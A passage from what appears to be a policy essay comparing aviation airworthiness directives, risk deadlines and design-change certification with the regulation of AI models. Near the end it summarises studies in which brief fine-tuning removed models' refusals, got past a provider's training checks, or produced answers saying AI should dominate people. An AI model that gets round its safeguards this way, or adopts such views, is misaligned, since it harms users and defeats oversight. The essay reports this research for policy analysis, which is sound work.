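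| Required in a directive | A320 emergency directive | Commission request under Article 93 | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe condition | Uncommanded elevator movement that could overstress the aircraft | A systemic risk or a breach of the Act | National security concerns; by Anthropic's account, a possible jailbreak |
| Affected products | Listed models, divided into two groups | The developer's model | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
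| Required action | Replace or modify the affected computers | Comply, reduce the risk, restrict, withdraw or recall | Suspend access for foreign nationals |
| Time allowed | Before the next flight after the effective date | The Commission decides | Unclear; Anthropic had complied by the next day |
| Effective date | 29 November 2025, 23:59 UTC | The Commission decides | 12 June 2026 |

Article 93 has no list of contents like the one in 21.A.3B, but the Commission generally has to give reasons for its decisions, so a formal request would probably cover most of the items on that list. The June order identified the products and the action clearly enough, but the public could not see a finding or a remedy that would end the suspension. An airline that read the A320 directive knew that L103+ would get its aircraft back into service. On 13 June, a company that had built its product on Fable 5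 had no comparable way to tell whether to wait a few days or start moving to another model.

The order also fitted the stated hazard poorly. If a jailbreak made the model dangerous, it was dangerous whoever used it, yet an order based on nationality would have left Americans with access. Anthropic removed their access too by shutting out everyone, which the order didn't require.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the outcome "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" and mentioned the suspicion that the administration was really pursuing its long dispute with the company over military uses of Claude. Without a published finding, outsiders can't tell whether that suspicion is fair. A government acting in good faith would therefore gain from publishing one.

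The Commerce Department could object that describing a jailbreak in public would teach people to use it. This concern is reasonable, and aviation has a procedure for it. When a directive contains information that could help someone attack an aircraft, EASA sends it only to the countries that have affected aircraft, and they pass it to operators who need to know. A public entry records that the directive exists and explains how an affected operator can get a copy. EASA's procedure strongly recommends publishing the full text after the deadline for the work has passed. The department could similarly have given Anthropic the details, announced that a finding existed, and published the full finding in July.

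American practice has since become only slightly clearer. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says the administration reportedly finalised a framework for frontier models in early August but declined to publish it, and calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) likewise describes a licensing system in practice, and reports that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

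### No State of Design

One government's order had withdrawn two models worldwide. A hospital in Oslo that used Fable 5 lost it on the same day as one in Ohio, without any assessment by a Norwegian regulator. For a hosted model, the developer's home government therefore has more practical power than a State of Design, which can only send its findings abroad and rely on other countries to apply them. But the home government has none of a State of Design's duties. No treaty requires the United States to tell Norway what is wrong with a model or when a fix is ready.

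AI has no established channel for reporting a safety problem found abroad to a regulator in the developer's home country. In aviation, if EASA is worried about an American aircraft, it asks the FAA what it intends to do, and can issue its own directive if it isn't satisfied with the answer. If the European Commission's evaluators found that an American AI model gave dangerous help with pathogens, the Commission could make the developer withdraw it in the EU. But the developer could keep offering it in Chile, and neither the Commission nor the United States would have a duty to warn anyone there.

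Open-weight models from China are an even harder case. The American framework leaves out open models and depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two advanced Chinese models. By aviation's logic, China would be the State of Design for both, but it is hard to imagine the United States and China automatically adopting each other's findings. Each country would be left with the powers of a State of Registry, and could forbid organisations on its territory to run a faulty version. Inspectors could check hospitals and banks, but they could hardly check everyone who runs a model on a laptop.

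Having two design authorities for one product can also create conflicting requirements. An American and a French company jointly design the CFM engines that power many airliners, and the FAA and EASA both act as State of Design. Each issues its own directives and doesn't adopt the other's. When these differ, as they sometimes do, an operator whose leasing or insurance contract refers to both has to show that it complies with both. An AI developer answering to both the US and the EU could face the same problem if one asked for a stricter filter and the other for a withdrawal.

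Aviation regulators adopt each other's directives under agreements built up over decades, and they know each other's work. Nothing like that exists for AI. A common format would be an easier place to start. If the Commission and CAISI published their findings under the five headings of a directive, a country without a testing laboratory could at least read a finding, decide whether it trusted the source, and apply it. The adopting document can be short. The FAA's version of the A320 directive mainly requires compliance with the European one, with four exceptions.

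## How long a known defect may stay in service

An airworthiness directive sets a deadline for the work it orders, and until then airlines can carry passengers in aircraft with a known defect. Grounding every affected fleet immediately would be safer for those passengers, but airlines would cancel thousands of flights over defects that would probably not have caused an accident in the few weeks before the repair. EASA counts the loss of air services as a harm to the public, and its guidance includes a method for calculating how long a repair campaign is allowed to take.

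### From a safety target to a deadline

The method starts from the target that airworthiness causes, which exclude things like navigation errors, should lead to no more than one catastrophe per 10 million flight hours in large aeroplanes. An aircraft that just meets this target has a 0.6% chance of such a catastrophe over a design life of 60,000 hours.

Some of that risk has to cover defects that nobody foresaw. EASA notes that an aircraft flying a tenth of its life at ten times the normal risk would have roughly double the average risk, which may be more than the public should bear. It suggests allowing unforeseen defects to add a third to the risk of the basic design. The design then accounts for three quarters of the lifetime total and unforeseen defects for one quarter. EASA also found that up to ten such defects might arise during an aircraft's life, so each repair campaign gets a tenth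 of the reserve:

- Lifetime risk: 60,000 hours × 1 in 10 million = 0.006
- Reserve for unforeseen defects: 0.006 ÷ 4 = 0.0015
- Share for one campaign: 0.0015 ÷ 10 = 0.00015, or 1.5 in 10,000

The average time an aircraft may fly before its repair is 0.00015 divided by the hourly rate at which the defect would cause a catastrophe. Suppose the Canadian engineers estimate that the thin bracket would destroy one aircraft every two million flight hours, a rate of 5 × 10^-7 per hour. The permitted average is then 300 hours, or about six weeks of normal flying. Because this is an average, airlines that repaired their aircraft at a steady pace could finish the last one after 600 hours.

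A risk of 1.5 in 10,000 is small for one aircraft but adds up over a fleet. If 600 aircraft have the thin bracket and fly for an average of 300 hours each, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.09. With 1,000 aircraft it is 0.15. EASA sets a separate limit of 0.1 for the whole fleet, which cuts the average flying time for 1,000 aircraft to 200 hours. Whatever the defect's rate, the fleet limit is stricter than the per-aircraft limit once a defect affects more than about 667 aircraft.

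The table gives most of EASA's values, and the last column applies the fleet limit to 1,000 aircraft.

| Catastrophes per flight hour from the defect | Average time to repair | Calendar time | Average time with 1,000 affected aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^-8 | 3,750 hours | 15 months | 2,500 hours |
| 1 × 10^-7 | 1,500 hours | 6 months | 1,000 hours |
| 2 × 10^-7 | 750 hours | 3 months | 500 hours |
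| 5 × 10^-7 | 300 hours | 6 weeks | 200 hours |
| 1 × 10^-6 | 150 hours | 3 weeks | 100 hours |
| Above 2 × 10^-6 | None with passengers | Grounded | None with passengers |

Without the cut-off in the last row, the formula would let an aircraft with a rate of 10^-5 fly for another 15 hours. That would hardly change the aircraft's lifetime risk, but passengers on those few flights would face a hundred times the target. EASA therefore sets the cut-off at 2 × 10^-6, which is twenty times the target and about twice the risk of a fatal accident from all other causes together. Above that rate, it sees no alternative to grounding the aircraft, except perhaps for specially authorised flights to bring it home empty.

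### Which aircraft carry the risk

Engineers could get a longer deadline by including aircraft without the defect when they average the risk, but EASA warns against this. Suppose a bad batch of brackets went into 50 of 1,000 aircraft, and each of those 50 has a catastrophe rate of 10^-5. If the records show which aircraft have the bad brackets, those 50 have to stay on the ground because they carry all the risk. Averaging over all 1,000 would lower the rate to 5 × 10^-7, which would seem to allow weeks of flying.

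If nobody knows which aircraft have the defective brackets, EASA lets engineers average the risk over the whole fleet. Better records can therefore mean a shorter deadline, but an airline with good records is still better off in practice, because it can ground a few aircraft and keep flying the rest at normal risk.

Before calculating anything, the engineers should look for ways to reduce the danger immediately, such as extra inspections, crew drills or restrictions on routes. The calculation then covers only the risk that remains. A similar calculation applies to less severe "hazardous" failures, with higher permitted rates and a fleet limit of 0.5 expected events.

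EASA acknowledges that these limits are rough. It describes past decisions about how much extra risk to accept, and for how long, as "a matter of some arbitrary judgement", and its own numbers are partly conventions. If it had planned for five unforeseen defects per aircraft instead of ten, all the times in the second column of the table would double. The inputs still take considerable judgement, and factors that can't be quantified may change the final decision. The result is also a theoretical maximum, so an airline that could replace its brackets next week without much expense or disruption shouldn't use the table to justify waiting six weeks.

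### The American method

The FAA's counterpart, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), dates from 2011. The agency released a draft revision for comment in March 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025). Under the draft, FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, engineers estimate how many people a defect will kill across the fleet:

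Expected deaths = occurrences of the defect per flight hour × flight hours flown by the fleet × probability that an occurrence leads to an accident × share of occupants killed × number of occupants

For aircraft with 150 or more people exposed, the guideline is three expected deaths. Engineers first apply it to the fleet's remaining life, to help decide whether the defect needs a mandatory correction, and then to the period before the correction is complete. If the correction is meant to prevent a second catastrophic airline accident, the guideline for that period drops to one expected death. For smaller aircraft, engineers leave out the number of occupants and use a limit of 0.02 "weighted events", where an accident that kills half the people on board counts as half an event.

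TARAM also includes an individual passenger's risk of death per flight hour. A risk above 10^-7 suggests a safety issue. Above 10^-6, the FAA should consider urgent action, and above 10^-5, aircraft shouldn't carry commercial passengers for any period.

The two agencies' methods can give very different time limits for the same bracket. Suppose that a crash kills half of the 160 people on board, and that each aircraft flies eight hours a day. With 1,000 aircraft and the same rate of 5 × 10^-7, the expected toll is 0.32 deaths a day, so the fleet reaches three expected deaths if repairs take just over nine days on average. EASA would allow 200 hours, or 25 days. A fleet of 20 would take about 470 days to reach three expected deaths, while EASA would allow 300 hours, or about 38 days. The individual risk of 2.5 × 10^-7 wouldn't call for urgent action under TARAM either. The American limit is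 therefore stricter for large fleets, while the European one gives more protection to people who fly on a rare type. But the FAA also tells its engineers to correct unacceptable risks as soon as reasonably practical, so they shouldn't wait the full 470 days.

EASA and the FAA also differ on how engineers should deal with uncertainty. EASA asks for reasonably cautious assumptions. The FAA asks for best estimates, because exaggerated risks could divert its limited staff from worse problems. When engineers are unsure of a value, it asks them to repeat the calculation with high and low values. TARAM has a separate method for parts that wear out. The cracked brackets had all been through more than 20,000 landings, so an engineer would use the ages of the aircraft to forecast how many more will crack, and then estimate how likely mechanics are to miss a crack until it causes an accident.

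The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), requested by Congress, found that most of the data used in TARAM came without any measure of uncertainty, that TARAM had no proper way to assess how reliably crews would respond, and that the FAA had only one recognised expert in the method. It also called for tools to analyse software reliability. It concluded that the analysis can't settle a decision when the uncertainty range around an estimate includes values on both sides of the guideline. According to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, TARAM's very precise figures, including those for the MAX, rest on subjective judgements.

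The FAA's draft policy, *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*, makes the TARAM calculation one of several factors in deciding whether a condition is unsafe. In some situations, it allows the agency to issue a directive before anyone has done the calculation.

### What a regulator would need to know about a model

Some of these inputs exist for a narrow use of AI. Suppose 50 hospitals use the medication agent from the earlier example, and each gives it four difficult notes from surgeons every night. The software firm can count the notes, and tests have shown that the model misreads about 3% of them. The regulator can therefore expect about six wrong cancellations a night if nobody catches the errors.

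It is much harder to estimate how many of those cancellations would kill someone. If one in 300 did, the agent would cause 0.02 deaths a night and reach the FAA's three expected deaths after 150 nights. If the regulator counted a single death as a catastrophe, the agent would reach EASA's fleet limit of 0.1 after five nights. We can't say whether the developer should have five nights or five months to correct the model until a regulator chooses a limit for medical AI, and EASA drew on years of accident statistics and debate to set its own target.

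The developer of a general-purpose model knows less. It can count conversations on its own servers, but it often can't tell which ones concern medicines, whether the user followed the advice, or what happened afterwards. It can't even count conversations with copies that run on other people's computers.

### A billion conversations a day

The scale of use creates a further difficulty. In an invented example, a model handles a billion conversations a day and, in one out of 10 million, wrongly tells someone that two medicines are safe to combine. Before release, the developer tested it on 100,000 conversations about everyday subjects and had about a 99% chance of seeing no such error. In use, the model makes the error 100 times a day. If one in 1,000 of these errors kills someone, the model causes a death about every ten days.

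To be 95% confident that the error rate was below one in 10 million, the developer would have had to check about 30 million conversations without finding an error. It could have found the problem sooner by concentrating its tests on questions about medicines, but only if it had already thought of that danger.

In the aviation example, 1,000 aircraft fly only 8,000 hours a day, so a rare defect takes much longer to show its effects. The invented model reaches three expected deaths in 30 days. If one death again counts as a catastrophe, it reaches EASA's figure of 0.1 expected catastrophes in one day. A regulator that considered total deaths would want the defect corrected immediately, but the risk in any single conversation is one in 10 billion, so a regulator that considered only the individual user would hardly care. Judging a model by total deaths also penalises it for being popular, even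 if it warns many more people about dangerous combinations than it misleads. EASA considers what the public loses when it grounds an aircraft, and a regulator deciding whether to withdraw this model would have to consider the people it helps.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The aviation calculation works best when aircraft fail one at a time. Cracks in metal appear on different days in different aircraft, so the first one found gives the designer a chance to warn other operators. Copies of an AI model can fail together, because every copy of the same version makes the same kind of mistake on the same kind of input. If a supplier of hospital software changes its template for surgeons' notes, hundreds of hospitals may send the model a confusing new format the next morning. An expected harm of 0.1 accidents could mean a 10% chance of one accident, or a one-in-10,000 chance of a thousand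 accidents on the same day. Both count equally against EASA's fleet limit, but the second could overwhelm hospitals before anyone had time to react. Copies of aircraft software can also fail together, which is one reason for regulators to act quickly on faults like the one in the A320's flight computers.

A deliberate attacker makes the failure rate meaningless. Suppose one random prompt in a billion gets past a model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Someone who finds such a prompt can use it a thousand times in a morning and post it online for others. Publishing a bracket's weakness doesn't make it crack any faster, so an aircraft designer can estimate next month's failures from last month's, but a developer can't do this for jailbreaks.

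TARAM also multiplies by the number of people on board. A crash may kill people on the ground as well, but there is a practical limit to the harm. There is no comparable number for a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. If a defect has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an epidemic that kills a million people, the expected toll is one death, which is below the FAA's guideline. If the epidemic would kill ten million, the expected toll is ten, which is above it. Nobody can estimate the probability or the death toll well enough to reliably tell these cases apart. EASA's cut-off therefore suits defects of this kind better than its division. A regulator could decide in advance which abilities a model must not make available to the public, and require the developer to stop access as soon as there is credible evidence that the model makes one of them available.

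### Certifying a failure rate

For ordinary errors, regulators could at least get a better starting figure. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority set the highest acceptable probability of failure, and the range of inputs over which that limit applies, before a system goes into use. The developer would then show by statistical sampling that the system stays within the limit. Levy and Perl argue that no major AI framework yet defines acceptable risk in numbers.

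The method tests a network without looking inside it. The tester picks sample inputs and makes many small random changes to each, such as adding glare to a photograph of a pedestrian. For each changed input, the tester records the network's highest confidence score for any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to fit one, the tester can calculate how often the network would give a wrong answer. The tester then averages these rates over the sample and adds a margin for error to get an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes if the bound is no higher than the authority's limit.

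Earlier work tested such estimates on small collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons. The estimates came within 1% of the exact answer and took under 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours. Levy and Perl also work through a car's emergency braking system to show how the steps would fit together, using aviation's limit of 10^-9 failures per hour. They acknowledge that a full validation on a deployed system is still to come.

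Meeting a limit that low would be very hard to prove. Hoeffding's inequality, the formula they use for the margin of error, requires about 2.3 × 10^18 sample inputs for a margin of 10^-9 at 99% confidence. Checking an error rate of around 1% on a hospital's medication lists, to within half a percentage point, is more realistic. It would take about 92,000 lists, which a developer could manage if it had that many with known correct answers.

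The method also has problems with language models. When testers introduced typing errors into text, the scores often didn't follow a normal distribution, which the formal guarantee requires. In one comparison the estimate was still within 0.17 percentage points of the true rate, so the estimates may be useful even without the guarantee. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of inputs until the scores are normally distributed. That is feasible for medication lists but would leave out most of what people ask a chatbot. The tester also needs the network's confidence scores, but many hosted models return only text.

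A certificate of this kind would not cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the agreed range, and the developer would have to repeat the test after every material update. Within those limits, it could still help to set a deadline for fixing a defect. If a medication agent had a certified error rate of 1% and hospitals began to see 3%, the regulator would know that about two thirds of the errors exceeded the accepted rate, and could calculate how quickly the excess errors were accumulating. Levy and Perl leave the choice of an acceptable rate to public deliberation, which they say no major jurisdiction has begun.

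### When the announcement adds to the danger

A directive about a defective bracket helps airlines without helping anyone break the bracket, but announcing a flaw that attackers can exploit also tells them where to look. This happened in October 2026 with PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. Two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run commands on a web server without logging in.

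*A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, said it had found one of the flaws in 2024 but stalled for months. The PHP team eventually prepared fixes and planned to release them on Thursday 22 October. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes how the flaws became public two days earlier, when screenshots of an anonymous post and of an attack tool spread online. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real, and the PHP team brought the release forward by a day. The leaked material was right about how serious the flaws were but wrong about most of the details. People shared one PHP setting as the remedy, but nobody mentioned the temporary measure that would have helped.

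Secrecy had already failed by then. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first known attempts to use the flaws came on 17 October, four days before the fixes, and that large-scale attempts began soon after the release. Many servers were also running outdated versions of PHP. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day trying to find out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix, and how to check that it was installed. An airline that tracks its parts by serial number can usually answer such questions within hours.

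Warnings filled the news and social media, and organisations in many countries hurried to install the fixes. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. That is hard to judge afterwards, because if few attacks succeeded, the danger may have been smaller than people feared, or organisations may have patched their servers in time.

EASA's table is based on the assumption that the risk stays the same while airlines do the work. For a flaw like PHP2Shell, the risk rises sharply on the day of the announcement, so the fix should be prepared beforehand, and operators may have only hours to act afterwards. Keeping the flaw secret to gain more time is risky, since attackers may find it on their own and operators can't protect themselves against a flaw they don't know about.

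The developer of a hosted model can avoid much of this problem by correcting the model before telling anyone about the defect. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o in 2025, and a developer can change a filter or a model's standing instructions within hours. When corrections are that fast, a table of how many weeks a defect may stay in service matters less than a rule about when the developer has to act.

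Some corrections take longer. Restoring the previous version doesn't help if the same jailbreak works on that version too, and a hastily written filter may block a hospital's legitimate questions about overdoses. The developer may then have to retrain the model while the filter stops most of the attacks. A regulator could set a time limit on relying on the filter, as EASA does when it accepts repeated inspections until a thicker bracket is ready. It could shorten that limit if testers find ways around the filter.

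A flaw in an open-weight model is harder to remedy than one in PHP. Once a website's owner has installed the PHP fix, an attacker can't use the old flaw against that site. But someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack can run the old version on their own computer, even if every hospital and bank has installed the corrected one. A deadline for operators can reduce ordinary errors in open-weight models but can't end this misuse, so the developer has to look for such flaws before publishing the parameters.

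## When someone else changes the design

Airlines often pay another company to alter their aircraft. A firm that has never built an airliner may fit a cargo door, new seats or a different autopilot, sometimes without the original designer's help. The designer's calculations and flight tests describe the unaltered aircraft, so someone has to check whether they still apply and deal with any defects the change causes.

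### Minor and major changes

European law classes a design change by its effect. EASA's published rule defines a minor change as one with "no appreciable effect" on an aircraft's mass, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on its airworthiness. Every other change is major. EASA's guidance treats a change as major if, for example, it alters the operating limitations, requires engineers to reassess much of the original evidence, or affects a function whose failure could be catastrophic. Even a change to a few lines of autopilot software can therefore be major. Whoever classifies a change should record the reasons, look for effects in other parts of the aircraft, and ask EASA if in doubt.

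The company that holds a design's type certificate can have a major change added to it, but any other company needs a supplemental type certificate. According to eCFR's *Supplemental Type Certificates*, a US supplemental certificate consists of the original type certificate and the approval of the change, so the new approval depends on the old one. Under eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, a company must apply for a new type certificate if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate compliance almost from the beginning.

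According to EASA, a European applicant must show that the change "and areas affected by the change" meet the requirements. The certificate covers only the configurations that the applicant examined, so the applicant can't assume that it covers a new version of the aircraft that the original designer certifies later.

The holder of a supplemental certificate has a type certificate holder's duties for the change, including reporting possible unsafe conditions and proposing remedies. The rules on expiry and transfer are also much the same for both certificates. Holders of minor changes don't need a reporting system, because a minor change by definition has no appreciable effect on safety.

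| Change | Who has the designer's duties for it | Rough counterpart for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | The holder of the approval, with lighter duties | Training a model to write in a hospital's house style, if its errors and refusals stay the same |
| Major, by the original designer | The type certificate holder | A new version from the original developer |
| Major, by another company | The supplemental type certificate holder | Training a model on surgeons' notes for an agent that can cancel prescriptions |
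| So extensive that nearly all the evidence needs redoing | The holder of a new type certificate | Training that gives a model a wide range of new abilities |

### Winglets on a small jet

The American company Tamarack developed winglets, or upturned wingtips, for the Cessna CitationJet, a small business jet. The winglets add just over six feet to the wingspan, according to AIN's *NTSB Revises Probable Cause for Citation Accident* (2024), which puts more load on the wing. Winglets are usually installed with extra structure to carry that load. Tamarack instead added small movable surfaces near the wingtips to counteract it, as the business aviation association NBAA (2019) explains.

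On 19 April 2019 EASA ordered operators to deactivate these surfaces before the next flight. Crews had reported malfunctions that upset the aircraft, and some pilots had struggled to recover. AOPA's *Wayward winglet prompts AD* reports that nearly 100 jets had the winglets and that Tamarack paid for the modification that corrected the fault. The FAA's order, *Airworthiness Directives; Textron Aviation, Inc. Airplanes* (2019), followed in May and covers three Cessna models, but only aircraft with these winglets.

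Tamarack supplied the remedy, not Textron, which now holds Cessna's type certificate. In July EASA accepted fixes from two of Tamarack's service bulletins as a way to lift the restriction. One of the bulletins dated from April 2018, a year before the emergency order, according to AIN's *EASA Approves Tamarack Fixes To Lift Atlas Emergency AD* (2019).

In a later directive, the FAA (2024) acted on a report that the system could stop relieving the load without warning the crew. The agency required placards beside the movable surfaces and a revision of the aircraft's flight manual.

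In 2018 a CitationJet with these winglets crashed in Indiana. American investigators first blamed uneven movement of the surfaces, but withdrew that finding after Tamarack petitioned them. According to FLYING's *NTSB Revises Probable Cause of 2018 Citation Crash*, they now say the pilot couldn't regain control after an uncommanded roll whose cause they couldn't determine. The crash shows how hard it can be to tell whether a change or the original aircraft was at fault, but it isn't evidence against the winglets.

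### When the fault is in the combination

In the 2024 case, nothing suggested that the original wing was weak, and the winglets were safe as long as their surfaces worked. The hazard came from combining them. The modifier is the first party responsible for such a hazard, because it had to show that both the new parts and the areas they affect comply.

The original designer has a formal role only if the modifier uses the designer's data under an arrangement between them. The designer must then confirm that it has no technical objection and agree to work with the modifier on the changed aircraft's continuing airworthiness. A modifier that prepares all its own data needs neither the confirmation nor the agreement, but it has to measure or calculate much that the designer already knows.

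Suppose another company had fitted heavier brakes to some of the Canadian airliners from the earlier example, and four of the six cracked brackets came from those aircraft. If the bracket lasts 60,000 landings with the original brakes but 20,000 with the heavier ones, the brake company has to report the defect and propose a remedy. If brackets also crack early on unaltered aircraft, the Canadian company's calculation is wrong too. Nobody knows in the first week which is true, so both companies should report, and neither may wait for the other to accept the blame.

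### One third of the original computation

The EU AI Act doesn't specify exactly when an altered model becomes a new one. The European Commission tried to settle this in July 2025 with its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Under these, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the altered model, and so takes on a developer's duties, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines count it as an indication of such a change if the modifier used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

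As written, this is a test of a change's effect, like aviation's, and computation is used as a sign of that effect. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's note, stresses that other criteria could also make a change significant. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* mentions only the one-third figure, and says that modifiers become providers in "exceptional circumstances". The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

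Many people who modify a model won't know how much computation the original developer used. The guidelines let them work from the Act's thresholds instead. For a model with systemic risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the cutoff as a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

A modifier that crosses the threshold has fairly light duties. It must document its changes and the new training data, but not the rest of the model. If the altered model poses systemic risk, its provider must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. These duties are closer to those of a supplemental certificate holder.

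Hardly any ordinary fine-tuning uses close to a third of the original training computation. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments a language model processes. For a model of a given size, computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so a modifier would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to reach the threshold. A set of 6,000 examples with 500 tokens each contains 3 million tokens, so the modifier could train on the whole set a million times and still be under the threshold.

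### What a small amount of training can do

Experiments have found large effects from training sets of about that size. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about a fifth of its answers were misaligned. Some recommended harmful acts, for instance, or said that AI should dominate people. The original model gave almost no such answers. The effect disappeared when the examples contained the same flawed code but the user had asked for it for a security class, so the code alone did not cause it. A person who reviewed only the model's programming would have missed the effect.

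Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, trained two models on a popular collection of about 50,000 harmless instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after this training, and had GPT-4 grade how harmful the replies were. The share graded most harmful rose from about 5% to just over 30% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from under 1% to about 16% for a small Llama 2 model from Meta. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples undid most of its refusals and cost less than 20 cents.

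All these models are now old, and developers have since worked on safeguards that survive further training, so the percentages are weak evidence about a model released this year. But a threshold set at a third of the original computation would have to be lowered by a factor of more than a million to cover changes of this kind.

Cheap changes can also make a model more capable. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, cite a 2023 review of techniques for improving a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Some techniques involve no training. The hospital's IT department also did no training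 when it made the most dangerous change to the system, which was giving the medication agent an account that could cancel prescriptions.

### Measuring the effect instead

Computation has practical advantages as a criterion. A modifier can estimate it before starting, but can discover the effect of training only afterwards, by testing the result. Testing costs money, and a three-person company may not know what to test for. With the threshold, thousands of small firms can also stop worrying about a developer's duties, which was part of the Commission's purpose.

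Still, a better test seems feasible. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's own research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) discuss comparing the two versions' abilities or individual answers directly, as well as using stand-ins such as computation and data. The hospital could give the original and altered models the same surgeons' notes and a set of safety tests from the developer. If the original misreads 20 notes out of 2,000 and the altered version misreads 60, the change has an appreciable effect. With only 200 notes, a difference between two errors and six could easily be due to chance.

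Aviation also offers a way to spare small firms. For light aircraft, EASA publishes methods for certain standard changes, and an owner who follows one doesn't need approval for the design. An AI developer could test and publish a training procedure, with limits on the data and a short list of final checks. Modifiers who followed it could skip the full comparison. The computing threshold could remain as a second trigger, since a company that uses a third of the original computing has probably changed something important.

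A test of the model alone would still miss changes in its use. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that a system can move into a higher risk tier when someone switches it from an ordinary use to a high-risk one. A hospital could take an agent that drafts its newsletters and use it to sort emergency patients without changing the agent's parameters. EASA's rule covers the aviation equivalent by treating a change to the operating limitations as a major change, even if nobody physically alters the aircraft.

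### Who should carry the duty?

Williams and colleagues, who also draw the comparison with winglets, set out three options. One is for a regulator to put duties on modifiers, such as registering, testing the altered model and reporting incidents. The regulator could then act directly against a dangerous change, and honest modifiers would know what to do. But there are a great many modifiers. By early 2025 the Hugging Face website hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently altered versions of others. The costs would fall hardest on small firms, some of which would give up or ignore the rules. A modifier with limited access to the model may also be unable to find or repair the damage it has done.

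The second option is to make original developers limit the risks of modification. They could vet customers, monitor what people train a hosted model on, forbid some changes, and leave a safety margin in their assessments for improvements others will make. Many already do some of this, and a regulator would have to deal with only a few well-resourced companies. However, no developer can foresee every change, and a cautious one might forbid useful modifications or store customers' data for longer than it should. The regulator would also have no direct authority over whoever modifies the model. A company could set up a subsidiary to do training that the rules forbid the parent to do.

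Finally, governments could issue voluntary guidance and leave the rest to tort law, which lets people sue when someone's carelessness harms them. This needs little or no new legislation, and courts can deal with dangers that no rule-maker thought of. But courts act after the harm, and a patient would struggle to prove which company was careless, or that the altered model caused the injury.

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now, and duties on original developers wherever a law already regulates their models. They would add duties for people who modify models only if harm continued, partly because they found verified cases of harm from modified models to be "surprisingly scarce". Modifiers would then have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or under control if they had knowingly made a significant change to a regulated model's safeguards, or had other reason to believe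 that their change could create an unacceptable risk.

This order is sensible for deliberate misuse but fits accidental cases poorly. A firm that weakens a model's refusals by training it on harmless text doesn't know it has done so, and has no reason to suspect a problem if it never tests the result. In aviation, the modifier's duty doesn't depend on what it knew. The brake company has to find out whether its brakes overload the bracket before any airline flies with them. A modest duty to run the developer's tests on an altered model before putting it to professional use would close much of this gap without making every small firm register.

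### After the download

When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, the original developer has more control than any aircraft designer. The training data passes through the developer's servers, and the developer can test the altered model and shut it off. But Williams and colleagues cite researchers who used OpenAI's own service to train GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions and did not set off the checks on data and outputs. OpenAI could still have withdrawn the altered model once it found out.

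Once someone has downloaded a model's parameters, the developer can't watch, vet or withdraw anything. Textron can look up which Cessnas have Tamarack's winglets because each aircraft is registered and its owner keeps records of modifications, whereas Meta can't find out who has retrained a copy of Llama. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many of the duties they propose for original developers are impractical for open models.

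Nobody expected Textron to repair Tamarack's winglets, and it would be similarly unfair to make a developer answer for whatever strangers do to its model. The developer is still responsible for the version it released, and the AI Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. If a hospital finds an error in an altered copy, it can run the same input through the original. If the original fails too, the developer is responsible for the error and should publish a warning and a corrected version.

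The developer is also responsible for changes it could have foreseen. If a few dollars' worth of training can remove a model's refusals, the model already had that weakness when the developer released it. The developer of an open-weight model should therefore test it with the refusals removed and use the results to decide whether to publish it. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest that people who remove a model's safeguards should have no obligations to the regulator if the developer had shown that the model couldn't pose an unacceptable risk without them.

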